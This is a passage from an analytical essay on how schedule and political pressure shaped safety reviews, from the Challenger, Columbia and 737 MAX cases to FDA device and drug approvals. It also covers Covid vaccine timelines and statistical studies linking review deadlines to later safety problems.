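Hindsight also affected what witnesses said they would have done. The launch director and Marshall's director both testified that they would have objected had they known how strongly the engineers felt. They probably believed it, but it was easy to say after the accident, and another dispute on the morning of the launch gives reason to doubt it. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich it could not assure NASA that launching with ice on the pad was safe. Aldrich consulted NASA's own engineers,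 who thought the ice would miss the orbiter, and went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and determined that ice did not cause the accident, but it also found that NASA had again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe, when it should have wanted proof that it was safe.

### Where the hurry came from

After the Challenger accident, rumours spread that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission took sworn statements from everyone involved in the launch decision, interviewed the people who would have arranged a live broadcast, and found no outside pressure to launch on that day.

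The political pressure had come earlier, as a demand for frequent flights. In 1982 President Reagan announced that the shuttle programme's first priority was to become fully operational and cheap to run. NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990 and managed nine in 1985, with some contract staff working 72 hours a week or more. The flight rate left less time to learn from each flight, which in effect shortened testing, although nobody had ordered that. NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle mission was still in orbit, and the inspection that found new ring erosion on that mission's boosters finished four days after the review.

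The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) took a harsher view of the politicians' part. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year contributed directly to unsafe launches, and that the administration, Congress and the committee itself had helped create the pressure. A committee has little to gain from blaming itself, so that part of the finding deserves some weight.

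The committee also disagreed with the Commission about the main cause. The Commission stressed a flawed decision process in which warnings were not passed upwards. The committee replied that information about the joints had been widely available, and that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 had covered it in detail. It blamed several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who had the facts but did not take them seriously enough.

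### Vaughan's account: getting used to damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went further in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers gradually came to accept abnormal results, rather than knowingly gambling with lives to keep a schedule. They saw an abnormal result, judged it tolerable after some analysis, and flew again without harm. They then came to expect that result, and accepting a slightly worse one required only a slightly larger allowance. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, schedules and budgets matter mainly because they shaped what everyone considered reasonable. She also argued that NASA's organizational layers kept people from seeing the whole picture, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as her idea of "structural secrecy".

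The designers of the shuttle's booster rockets expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the joints. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, responded by working out how much erosion a ring could stand. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches and defended it as acceptable with evidence that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that a ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone fixed or explained the problem. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

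The engineers went along with most of this. In February 1985, Thiokol told Marshall that another cold flight could show the same damage, but called this "not desirable but … acceptable". The August briefing called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" and still recommended flying. In December, at Marshall's prompting, McDonald himself asked NASA to close the ring problem in its tracking system while work on a repair continued. When the engineers objected seven weeks later, Marshall answered them partly with their own earlier reasoning.

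But several people never got used to the damage. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported in 1977 that leaving the joint design unchanged was "unacceptable", and drafted two memos of protest that his branch chief signed. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with "HELP!" and told colleagues the company should ship no more motors until it had a repair. Not everyone followed the rules, either. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Aldrich did not know about this one.

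Vaughan's theory of gradual acceptance is weakest in explaining the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation. By then the engineers who knew the O-rings best no longer accepted the risk, and Thiokol had formally recommended against launching. Lund testified that he had never met such a response from Marshall before, which does not sound like routine. Gradual acceptance better explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints in 1986 and why the engineers had prepared such a weak case, but Marshall's resistance and Thiokol's wish to satisfy its customer better explain the reversal. A rule protecting dissenters on the eve of a launch might have saved Challenger, but it would have left the joint in service for later cold-weather launches.

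### Columbia and the date from the budget plan

Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, also with seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing. In this case the investigators did find a politically important date, but it was for a different project and fell a year after the accident.

The International Space Station was late and over budget, and by 2001 NASA had to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. A task force recommended saving money by limiting the shuttle to four station flights a year. Managers rearranged the order of assembly to fit and scheduled the flight carrying Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, for 19 February 2004. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the date was realistic when NASA first approved it, and that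 managers had assumed they could move it if they needed to.

Flights then slipped but the deadline stayed the same, so by late 2002 NASA needed to launch ten missions in under 16 months. The agency's new head, Sean O'Keefe, had proposed the station's management plan while at the White House budget office, and the employees who talked to the board associated the deadline with him. His monthly briefings tracked how many days of margin remained, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February. To recover time, the station programme narrowed the scope of some tests, ran tasks in parallel and planned a third shift. The shuttle programme reduced its requirements for structural inspections.

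The clearest connection with the accident is how shuttle managers handled an earlier loss of foam, in October 2002, from the same part of the tank. They had classified every previous loss of this kind that they knew of as an in-flight anomaly, which required a formal resolution, but they did not classify this one that way. They asked for an explanation by a date after the next launch, then let the deadline move to after Columbia's launch.

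The Node 2 deadline helps explain why the last clear warning got so little attention, but not why NASA tolerated foam strikes. Debris had hit the shuttle on every flight for two decades before the date was set, and Columbia was not even going to the station. The foam is a better example of Vaughan's theory than the O-rings are, because there was no equivalent of Thiokol's refusal on the night before Challenger's launch. The board used Vaughan's phrase, but its report is not independent support for her theory, since she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

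The Columbia board asked whether there had been undue pressure to meet the date. Its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, remarked that every manager had denied any schedule pressure while the people below them reported a great deal, according to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003). The board sided with the workforce. This lowers the value of the sworn denials in the Challenger inquiry. They are good evidence that no official called to demand a launch, but a manager who thinks of the date as simply the plan can truthfully swear that nobody pressed him while pressing everyone else to meet it.

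### How the 737 MAX came to rely on one sensor

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, months after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its rival A320. The new aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on older 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by automatically tilting the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

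The first version of MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the nose that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If the pilots corrected the tail and the vane still gave a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down again.

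The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later killed 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly. The FAA (2022) treats MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail as separate safety issues.

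A single sensor had looked acceptable because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and react within about four seconds, as they would to other faults in the tail controls. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about lesser hazards. Boeing's assumption meant that an MCAS failure was not classified as catastrophic, so the system did not need a second sensor. If the assumption was wrong, the classification was wrong too, but the system would still pass every later check against that classification.

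Boeing had evidence that it might be wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing did not share this test result with the FAA.

### Testing on the FAA's behalf

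Some of the Boeing employees who knew about that session were also working for the FAA. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets a manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking. Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. They examined designs, witnessed tests and approved results on the agency's behalf. The FAA decided which items to keep for its own specialists, and over the course of the MAX project it handed most of the items over to Boeing.

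This delegated testing has a sensible basis, because the people who designed an aircraft usually understand it best. But Dessein's case for delegation depends on the two parties having reasonably close interests, and Boeing's were not very close to the FAA's on the important question of whether pilots needed simulator training. The company had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without it, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that proved untrue. A finding that MCAS was new and difficult would therefore cost Boeing money even if it caused no delay.

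Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record the concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials who knew only of a weaker version of the system agreed. A jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud.

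In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the 737 MAX's certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, according to AINonline (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Each specialist could approve one part of the system without seeing how the parts worked together. The panel's evidence establishes that pressure existed, but surveys would be needed to find out how many employees felt it.

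The Transportation Department's inspector general examined who knew that MCAS had become stronger. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about it, but the agency's certification engineers did not. Boeing withheld information from the people who most needed it, and the FAA failed to pass on what some of its own staff had learned, much as Marshall had failed to tell Aldrich.

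### Three objections and where they went

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing did not change the design. It later argued that its engineers raise such questions all the time, and that its hazard analysis had found one sensor acceptable. This defence has some merit, but the evidence about Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, is more troubling. He approved the stronger MCAS three months after the email, and told the House committee's investigators that he had not known it relied on a single sensor.

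Curtis Ewbank, who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, had wanted Boeing to consider "synthetic airspeed", a feature of the newer 787 that compares several data sources and can detect a faulty sensor. In an internal complaint filed after the crashes, he wrote that managers had rejected the idea because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. He acknowledged that he could not be certain it would have prevented the accidents. This is one participant's account, given in hindsight, but it fits Boeing's documented wish to avoid training. If he is right, managers rejected a safety improvement partly because regulators might have noticed it.

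The third objection came from several FAA specialists, who argued that the MAX did not adequately protect its rudder cables from fragments of a burst engine. Boeing answered that the danger was remote and a redesign impractical at that stage, and FAA managers accepted its case over their specialists' disagreement. This was an override, unlike the reversal at Thiokol, because the managers knew of the objection, had the authority to decide, and left a record. The public learned of the dispute only because of the two crashes, neither of which involved the rudder cables.

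### How much of this was shortened testing

Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the House committee's staff as writing that the schedule pressure was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme. The staff also found that Boeing had saved money by cutting thousands of hours from electronics retesting, flight-test support and engineering simulator work. These cuts shortened testing, but nobody has shown that the missing hours would have exposed the danger of MCAS, which a test in 2012 had already revealed.

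The MAX's main failures were a poor design that relied on one sensor, a wrong assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, and the withholding of documents and a simulator result. Three more months of testing under the same reaction-time assumption might well have produced only more passes. Deadlines and money could still have contributed to each of these failures by making a second sensor, a new training course or a fresh hazard analysis unwelcome. But a rule guaranteeing a minimum number of test days would not have caught most of them.

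Tests had exposed the poor design of Challenger's joint nine years before the accident, and the night before launch the engineers already had enough data to justify waiting. Columbia is the closest of the three cases to an investigation being cut short, because managers let the shuttle fly before a team had explained the previous foam loss. No politician or executive simply told the testers to stop early in either shuttle accident or in the 737 MAX case.

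### Disagreement over the MAX

Investigators agree that MCAS pushed both aircraft down on false readings, but differ over whose failure mattered most. In the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's Democratic leaders blame faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. In a statement that AJOT published, they interpreted the inspector general's timeline as showing that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that now needed review.

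These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can follow every step of its process while its engineers still don't know what they are certifying. The inspector general's first report, DOT OIG (2020), gave a timeline and made no recommendations, which is partly why each party could find support in it. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the inspector general's final report, in February 2021, criticised the FAA's certification guidance and processes themselves. By then Congress had passed a law changing aircraft certification. Indonesia's investigators identified a wider set of causes, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency as well as the design and its approval. Investigators who want to prevent the next accident list everything that could have prevented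 this one, while legislators tend to look for the people who should have known better.

The MAX inquiries all depended on what Boeing and the FAA handed over. After a 20-month investigation, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. It also found that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test during the MAX's return to service. The test was meant to measure how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, and whistleblowers told the committee that Boeing staff had coached the pilots beforehand. The FAA said the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the whistleblowers were right, this was undue pressure that did not involve the length of testing. Pilots who know what is coming can react in four seconds, so the test would have confirmed the assumption about reaction times that had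 helped cause the crashes.

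## Case records from medical regulators

One of the fullest agency records of a dispute between reviewers and their superiors concerns the Menaflex, a crescent-shaped implant made of cow collagen for damaged knees. The FDA cleared it in December 2008 against the advice of every reviewer on the team, then investigated its own decision. Its *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009) drew on internal documents and interviews with 22 current and former employees. Andrew von Eschenbach, the commissioner at the time of the clearance, declined to be interviewed.

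### What the knee implant had to show

A new medical device can reach the American market by a slow route or a quick one. The slow route is full approval, for which the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. This usually takes extensive clinical research. The quick route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, requires the device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different safety questions.

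The older device may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older one. Small differences can add up over several clearances, which the FDA calls "predicate creep". By the time the Menaflex came up for review, the agency had cleared surgical meshes for the lung, the spine, the shoulder and anal fistulas, all within a category that once consisted of simple reinforcing sheets.

ReGen Biologics, the New Jersey company that made the Menaflex knee implant, first met FDA reviewers in the early 1990s, and they advised it to expect the slower review route. The company began a randomised trial comparing the implant with the standard operation, which trims away the damaged part of the meniscus, the knee's cushion of cartilage. The reviewers concluded that early results did not show the implant was effective. ReGen then applied in December 2005 to have the implant cleared as a surgical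 mesh.

### Three applications

The FDA handled the first application badly. In February 2006 reviewers sent a refusal letter without the customary request for more information, and met with ReGen five days later without mentioning it. A manager made them withdraw the letter. They refused the application again in July because no earlier mesh had been cleared for use where it would bear forces like those in the knee. Donna-Bea Tillman, who headed the Office of Device Evaluation, upheld the refusal but invited ReGen to apply again with a revised description of the implant's use. The reviewers disagreed with the invitation.

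Tillman refused the second application herself in August 2007. A year after surgery, patients with the implant had on average 73% of their meniscus tissue, compared with an assumed 50% for those who had the standard operation. But the extra tissue made no measurable difference to pain, function, patients' own assessments or X-rays.

ReGen did not use the normal appeal. By December 2007, members of Congress were calling the FDA on its behalf. Senators Robert Menendez and Frank Lautenberg and Representatives Steven Rothman and Frank Pallone, all from New Jersey, contacted the commissioner's office. The head of the FDA's legislative office said it was the most extreme pressure from Congress he had seen. The commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, gave ReGen a 90-minute meeting in January 2008. He then told Daniel Schultz, the director of the FDA's device centre, to follow the science, apply the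 right legal standard and reach a decision.

ReGen had a reasonable legal argument. It complained that reviewers were comparing the implant with an operation, when the law called for a comparison with other devices. The FDA's lawyers agreed, and advised that the agency could not require proof of clinical benefit on this route. The reviewers were asking whether the implant helped patients, but the law may not have let them require evidence that it did.

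Schultz suggested a third application, limited to long-standing injuries, and ReGen filed it in July 2008. A review cycle normally lasts 90 days, but Schultz asked for a decision in three weeks because von Eschenbach wanted a quick result. According to an attachment to the FDA review, the reviewers in practice had several days. They again found against the implant, and Tillman agreed in a September memorandum, but the FDA did not send ReGen a refusal.

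Schultz took the question to a panel of outside experts instead. The commissioner had the panel convened in about half the usual time, so members had a week to read the papers and several experienced members could not attend. ReGen said it had been treated unfairly, and Schultz barred the review team from speaking because he worried the company would call the meeting tainted. Officials outside the team also rewrote its questions for the panel. The panel thought the implant was basically safe and about as effective as the older meshes. One member noted that there was no evidence the shoulder meshes were particularly effective, and concluded that the implant was at least as good.

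After the meeting, Schultz gave the reviewers two days to reconsider. All of them still advised against clearance, as did a second group of FDA scientists who had examined the application separately. Tillman changed her recommendation, relying on the panel's discussion. Schultz cleared the implant on 18 December and wrote down his reasons two days later. The clearance also covered recent injuries, which ReGen had left out of its third application.

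### Was it an override?

Schultz had the authority to overrule his staff, and the FDA's investigators found no sign that anyone had told a reviewer what to conclude. But neither his memorandum nor Tillman's answered the reviewers' objections, so a later reader could not tell why he had overruled them. In 2016, by contrast, the FDA's drug chief explained at length why she was overruling reviewers on eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug.

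The commissioner's part looks more like undue pressure, because he cut the time for the work without offering evidence that it needed less. Tillman told investigators she sensed that he wanted a fast decision in ReGen's favour. Schultz denied any coercion and said he was undecided until the panel met, which matched what several colleagues remembered. One witness recalled the commissioner advising him to follow the panel because "this is going to blow up". The investigators could not establish whether pressure changed the result, partly because the record contained so few reasons for the decision.

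The rush probably harmed the reviewers' work less than everyone else's. The reviewers documented their objections fully even in two days. The panel had a harder job because it had a week to read and no chance to hear the reviewers argue their case.

### The reversal and the court

In March 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that lobbying had driven the clearance, and the FDA's new leaders ordered the investigation. A new team of scientists then found against the implant. A second outside panel considered it generally safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. In October 2010 the agency announced that the clearance had been a mistake, because the implant was meant to grow replacement tissue while the older meshes only reinforced existing tissue (FDA, 2010). It withdrew the clearance in March 2011.

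ReGen sued, then went bankrupt while the case was pending. Its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, took over the suit and lost in the district court. It won on appeal in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), where the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the FDA had used the wrong procedure. The court held that Congress had provided a way to move a device into a stricter class, with public notice and a chance to comment, and that the agency could not avoid it by claiming an inherent power to correct its mistakes. The dissenting judge thought that procedure was meant for new information about a device, not for a clearance that was wrong from the start.

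The FDA had argued that political pressure justified the shortcut. The majority replied that members of Congress had pressed the agency from both sides, that speaking up for constituents is part of their job, and that nothing in the record amounted to misconduct. It also noted that no one had been disciplined, but this is weak evidence because the FDA had investigated its procedures, not whether any individual had done wrong. The court did not decide whether the implant worked or whether the original clearance had been right.

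The implant became available again to American patients in November 2015 (Orthopedics This Week, *Collagen Meniscus Implant Reaches U.S. Patients*, 2015). In May 2017, the FDA cleared a larger version through the same 510(k) process (FDA, 2017).

There is little sign that the implant injured many people. Healio (2010) reported that when the FDA announced the reversal, ReGen's chief executive said about 3,000 Europeans had received the implant without a safety problem. The reviewers had been more worried, because some patients needed further surgery or had the implant removed, and recovery took six months. *Satisfactory clinical results and low failure rate of medial collagen meniscus implant* cites a 311-patient trial in which patients who had the standard operation were 2.7 times as likely to need another within five years as those who received the implant. The paper's own 20-year results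 come from very few patients. If the clearance did harm, it probably did so by putting some patients through a long recovery for little benefit.

### The scientists who went to Congress

During the Menaflex dispute, nine FDA device scientists complained about their managers more generally, writing to von Eschenbach in May 2008, a House committee in October and President-elect Obama's transition team in January 2009. KFF Health News' *Nine FDA Scientists Ask Obama Transition Team To Implement Reforms at Agency* quotes their charge that managers had "corrupted and distorted" the review of devices. The scientists wanted the Office of Device Evaluation split into several offices with rotating heads, according to an article posted by the National Whistleblower Center (2018).

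The scientists' best-documented example was iCAD's SecondLook, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The New York Times obtained internal files on the case, and Orr reposted its article, *In F.D.A. Files, Claims of Leniency*. The scientists objected that iCAD had never tested the software with radiologists using it as they would in practice. According to an internal review, it could lead to missed cancers, needless biopsies and extra radiation. A supervisor approved the software after a call from Christopher Shays, a Connecticut congressman. Fujifilm's medical business, which sold the screening equipment used with SecondLook, was based in his district.

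Shays said he had asked only for a final decision. That may be true, and a congressman can fairly ask that of a slow agency. But a supervisor who hears from a congressman on a company's behalf can guess that approval would end the calls. iCAD's chief executive said the company had done all the appropriate testing and that reviewers kept asking for more.

The scientists also said that a supervisor had forced them to alter reviews, which would be a worse abuse than overruling them. The Menaflex investigators found no sign of this in the case they examined, where every reviewer denied being asked to change a recommendation. That doesn't disprove the charge about other devices, but it is a reason not to treat the whole office as corrupt. In April 2009 a group of the scientists wrote to Obama on FDA letterhead that wrongdoing "permeates all levels" of the agency. They also gave a stronger example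 from 2005, when Schultz approved a nerve stimulator over the objections of more than twenty scientists, medical officers and managers.

Nobody seems to have traced injuries to the SecondLook decision. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues later compared mammograms read with and without this kind of software and found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. This supports the scientists' demand for tests with radiologists, although the study covered the technology as a whole rather than one approval.

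### Reading the scientists' email

In April 2010 the FDA began monitoring the office computer of one of the scientists, and it later added four more. The software took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded each keystroke. The length of the monitoring varied, and the last of it ended in October 2011. The software captured messages to Congress, journalists and the office that handles whistleblower complaints.

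The FDA had a serious reason to look for a leak. Companies give the agency trade secrets so that it can judge their products, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison. Newspapers had quoted confidential files, and GE Healthcare had complained after an article revealed details of its application for a scanner. An earlier audit had found that the first scientist was the only person to open certain leaked files without a valid reason. Walter Harris, the FDA's chief operating officer, defended the agency's duty to keep such information secret in *Monitoring FDA Personnel's Use of Agency Information Technology Systems* (2014). He cited an FDA chemist who received a five-year sentence for trading drug company shares on inside information. He also pointed out that staff saw a warning about monitoring whenever they logged on.

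The HHS Office of Inspector General found the concern about leaks reasonable in its *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). It found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture messages to Congress or the press, or had opened the keystroke logs. But the software collected everything, and managers had not properly checked beforehand whether using it complied with the Constitution and whistleblower protection laws. In a statement published in Intellectual Property Watch's *US Congress Committee Issues Report On Highly Invasive FDA Surveillance Of Employees* (2014), Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Chuck Grassley, both Republicans, called the surveillance unprecedented in scope and said the agency still did too little to protect whistleblowers.

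The monitoring started more than a year after the SecondLook approval, so it cannot have influenced that decision, but it probably affected later ones. A reviewer who learns that managers have read a colleague's letters to Congress may well keep the next objection mild, even if the managers were only looking for trade secrets.

### Two months of follow-up

In September 2020 the FDA drafted advice for Covid-19 vaccine makers on what they would need for emergency authorisation, which allows a product to be used before full approval. It wanted at least half the trial participants to be followed for at least two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and two months of follow-up would also give an early idea of whether protection lasted.

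The large trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had started in late July, and participants needed two doses three or four weeks apart, so the standard made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. On 23 September, President Trump said that the White House might or might not approve the standard, and that it sounded like a political move. The New York Times reported on 5 October that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, were blocking the document because of its two-month provision.

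The next day the FDA published the same standard in briefing papers for its vaccine advisers. The White House then cleared the guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job". The briefing papers had made the agency's technical judgment public without its first having to persuade the White House, so companies knew what reviewers would ask for whether or not the guidance was cleared.

The FDA applied the standard. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied on 20 November with the required follow-up, and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna's came a week later. On 11 December, the Washington Post reported that Meadows had told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the Pfizer vaccine that day or prepare to resign. Hahn disputed this and said he had been encouraged to keep working quickly. The agency's advisers had already voted 17 to 4 in favour,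 so the pressure could have brought authorisation forward by only hours.

The White House delayed the guidance, but nobody shortened the follow-up. If Pfizer was waiting only for the two-month mark, the standard delayed its application by 11 days, at a time when more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. The company could keep making doses in the meantime, which reduced the harm from the delay. The extra weeks also could not reliably reveal myocarditis, a heart inflammation that the vaccines cause in rare cases, mostly in young men. A trial of some 40,000 people was too small for that, however long the follow-up, and the risk became apparent only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

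### Full approval and boosters in 2021

The Biden administration faced similar accusations. The FDA granted Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021, ahead of a target date of January 2022. In 2024 the Republican staff of a House Judiciary subcommittee published emails and testimony from Marion Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, and her deputy, Philip Krause. According to the subcommittee, Gruber had warned that the faster timetable might not allow a thorough review while evidence about myocarditis was growing. It said that Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, and Peter Marks, Gruber's superior, pressed for speed, and that Marks took over the review. It also said that Woodcock had linked approval to states' ability to require vaccination.

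This is good evidence that senior officials hurried the review over the objections of the people running it, but weaker evidence that the White House made them do it or that the result was wrong. The Delta variant was spreading quickly that summer, and the FDA said it had moved staff and resources to the application. It also had far more data than in 2020. About 12,000 vaccinated trial participants had been followed for at least six months, and millions of people had already had the vaccine. The approved label carried a warning about myocarditis, and the FDA ordered further studies of the condition.

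People aged 16 and over could already get the vaccine, so approval did not by itself expose a new group to the risk, but it did make mandates easier. The Pentagon announced one for the armed forces the next day, so some young men who would have declined the vaccine presumably took it. Whether that harmed them on balance depends on their risk from Covid-19, and a few more weeks of review would probably not have settled that question.

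The booster case is clearer. On 18 August the White House announced that boosters for adults would begin in the week of 20 September, before the FDA had finished examining them. The plan formally depended on the agency's decision, but a public date makes refusal awkward. Gruber and Krause announced their departures two weeks later. In September, *Considerations in boosting COVID-19 vaccine immune responses* (2021), which they wrote with other scientists, argued that the evidence did not yet show a need for boosters in the general population.

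On 17 September the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 2 against a Pfizer booster for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously supported one for people over 65 and those at high risk. The FDA followed the narrower recommendation for most of that autumn. The White House's date had put pressure on the reviewers but had not determined their answer. On 19 November the agency opened boosters to all adults, which was close to the position the White House had announced. By then it had more data and a winter wave was approaching, so the change does not prove that it gave in to pressure.

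### Fewer reviewers and faster reviews

In February 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed many recently hired federal employees, including reviewers in the FDA's device centre. Reuters reported that about 20 of them worked in the office that oversees brain implants, including Neuralink's. Elon Musk, who owns Neuralink, was leading the government's cost-cutting, but Reuters's sources did not believe the employees were dismissed because of their work on Neuralink. Within about a week the agency asked many of the device staff to come back. In April the health department cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs and said it had spared reviewers. Nobody has yet linked a particular faulty device to the cuts.

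The pressure for speed became explicit in June 2025, when the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced priority vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities. The agency promises voucher holders a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Part of the difference depends on when the count starts, because companies must submit manufacturing information and draft labelling at least 60 days before the final application. The agency also brings its specialists together for a joint review rather than passing the file from one office to the next. Some of the time saved could therefore come from less waiting, with no loss of scrutiny.

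Staff had several objections. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that reviewers had received little information about how the programme worked, and that people handling a voucher application for an obesity pill had been told they could skip certain regulatory steps. Staff also questioned who could lawfully approve a drug under the programme, since senior leaders were taking a larger part in decisions that career scientists normally make. Richard Pazdur, the agency's longtime head of cancer medicine, had raised legal concerns before he retired in December 2025, weeks after taking charge of the drug centre. The health department replied that the programme kept to rigorous scientific standards while getting useful treatments to patients sooner.

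The obesity pill shows why it matters which drugs get vouchers. Its maker, Eli Lilly, had agreed with the White House to lower prices, and the administration announced the voucher and the deal together. A cheaper drug for a common condition is a good reason to want a quick decision, but the reviewers know that refusing the drug would embarrass a government that has already advertised the deal.

Reuters reported in January 2026, based on internal documents, that the FDA had postponed decisions on two voucher drugs past the promised dates after its scientists raised concerns about safety or effectiveness, including the death of a patient who had taken one of them. It is too early to say whether the shorter reviews have led the FDA to approve a drug it would have rejected after a longer one, because the first approvals under the programme came only in December 2025 and a rare side effect can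 take years to show up.

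## Statistical studies of review deadlines

Even without a voucher, nearly every new drug since the 1990s has had a target date for its FDA review. Researchers have used records of those reviews to study whether drugs approved in a hurry turn out worse.

### Fees in return for dates

From the 1970s on, critics complained more about the years the FDA took to approve good drugs than about its refusing them. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to finish 90% of reviews by a set date. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative. Other drugs had a 12-month deadline, cut to 10 months after 1997.

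The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by KFF Health News. The 2001 average was still longer than the FDA's targets because the targets are deadlines for a decision, and the FDA can meet them by sending an application back for more work.

Although no law compels the agency to meet the dates, it is under pressure to do so because Congress has to renew the fees every few years. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk. A late drug can no longer count towards the year's target, so the agency has the most reason to hurry in the last weeks before the date and less reason afterwards.

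Drug approvals cluster around the review deadlines. In a sample of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, a priority drug still waiting in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as a drug at the same stage before the law. It was about twice as likely in the fourth month and one and a half times as likely in the eighth, though the seventh month was also high. For ordinary drugs, approvals first clustered in the twelfth month, and the cluster moved when the target changed to ten months, which is hard to explain by anything except the target.

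### Drugs approved just before the date

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before their target date with drugs approved at any other time. The drugs approved just before the date were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, by the manufacturer or the FDA, and more likely to receive a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

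Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the analysis in a letter to the same journal that July. Carpenter's 2012 paper, written with new co-authors, used more years of data, covering 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The table gives the odds of each later event for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The 2008 column shows the figures as first published.

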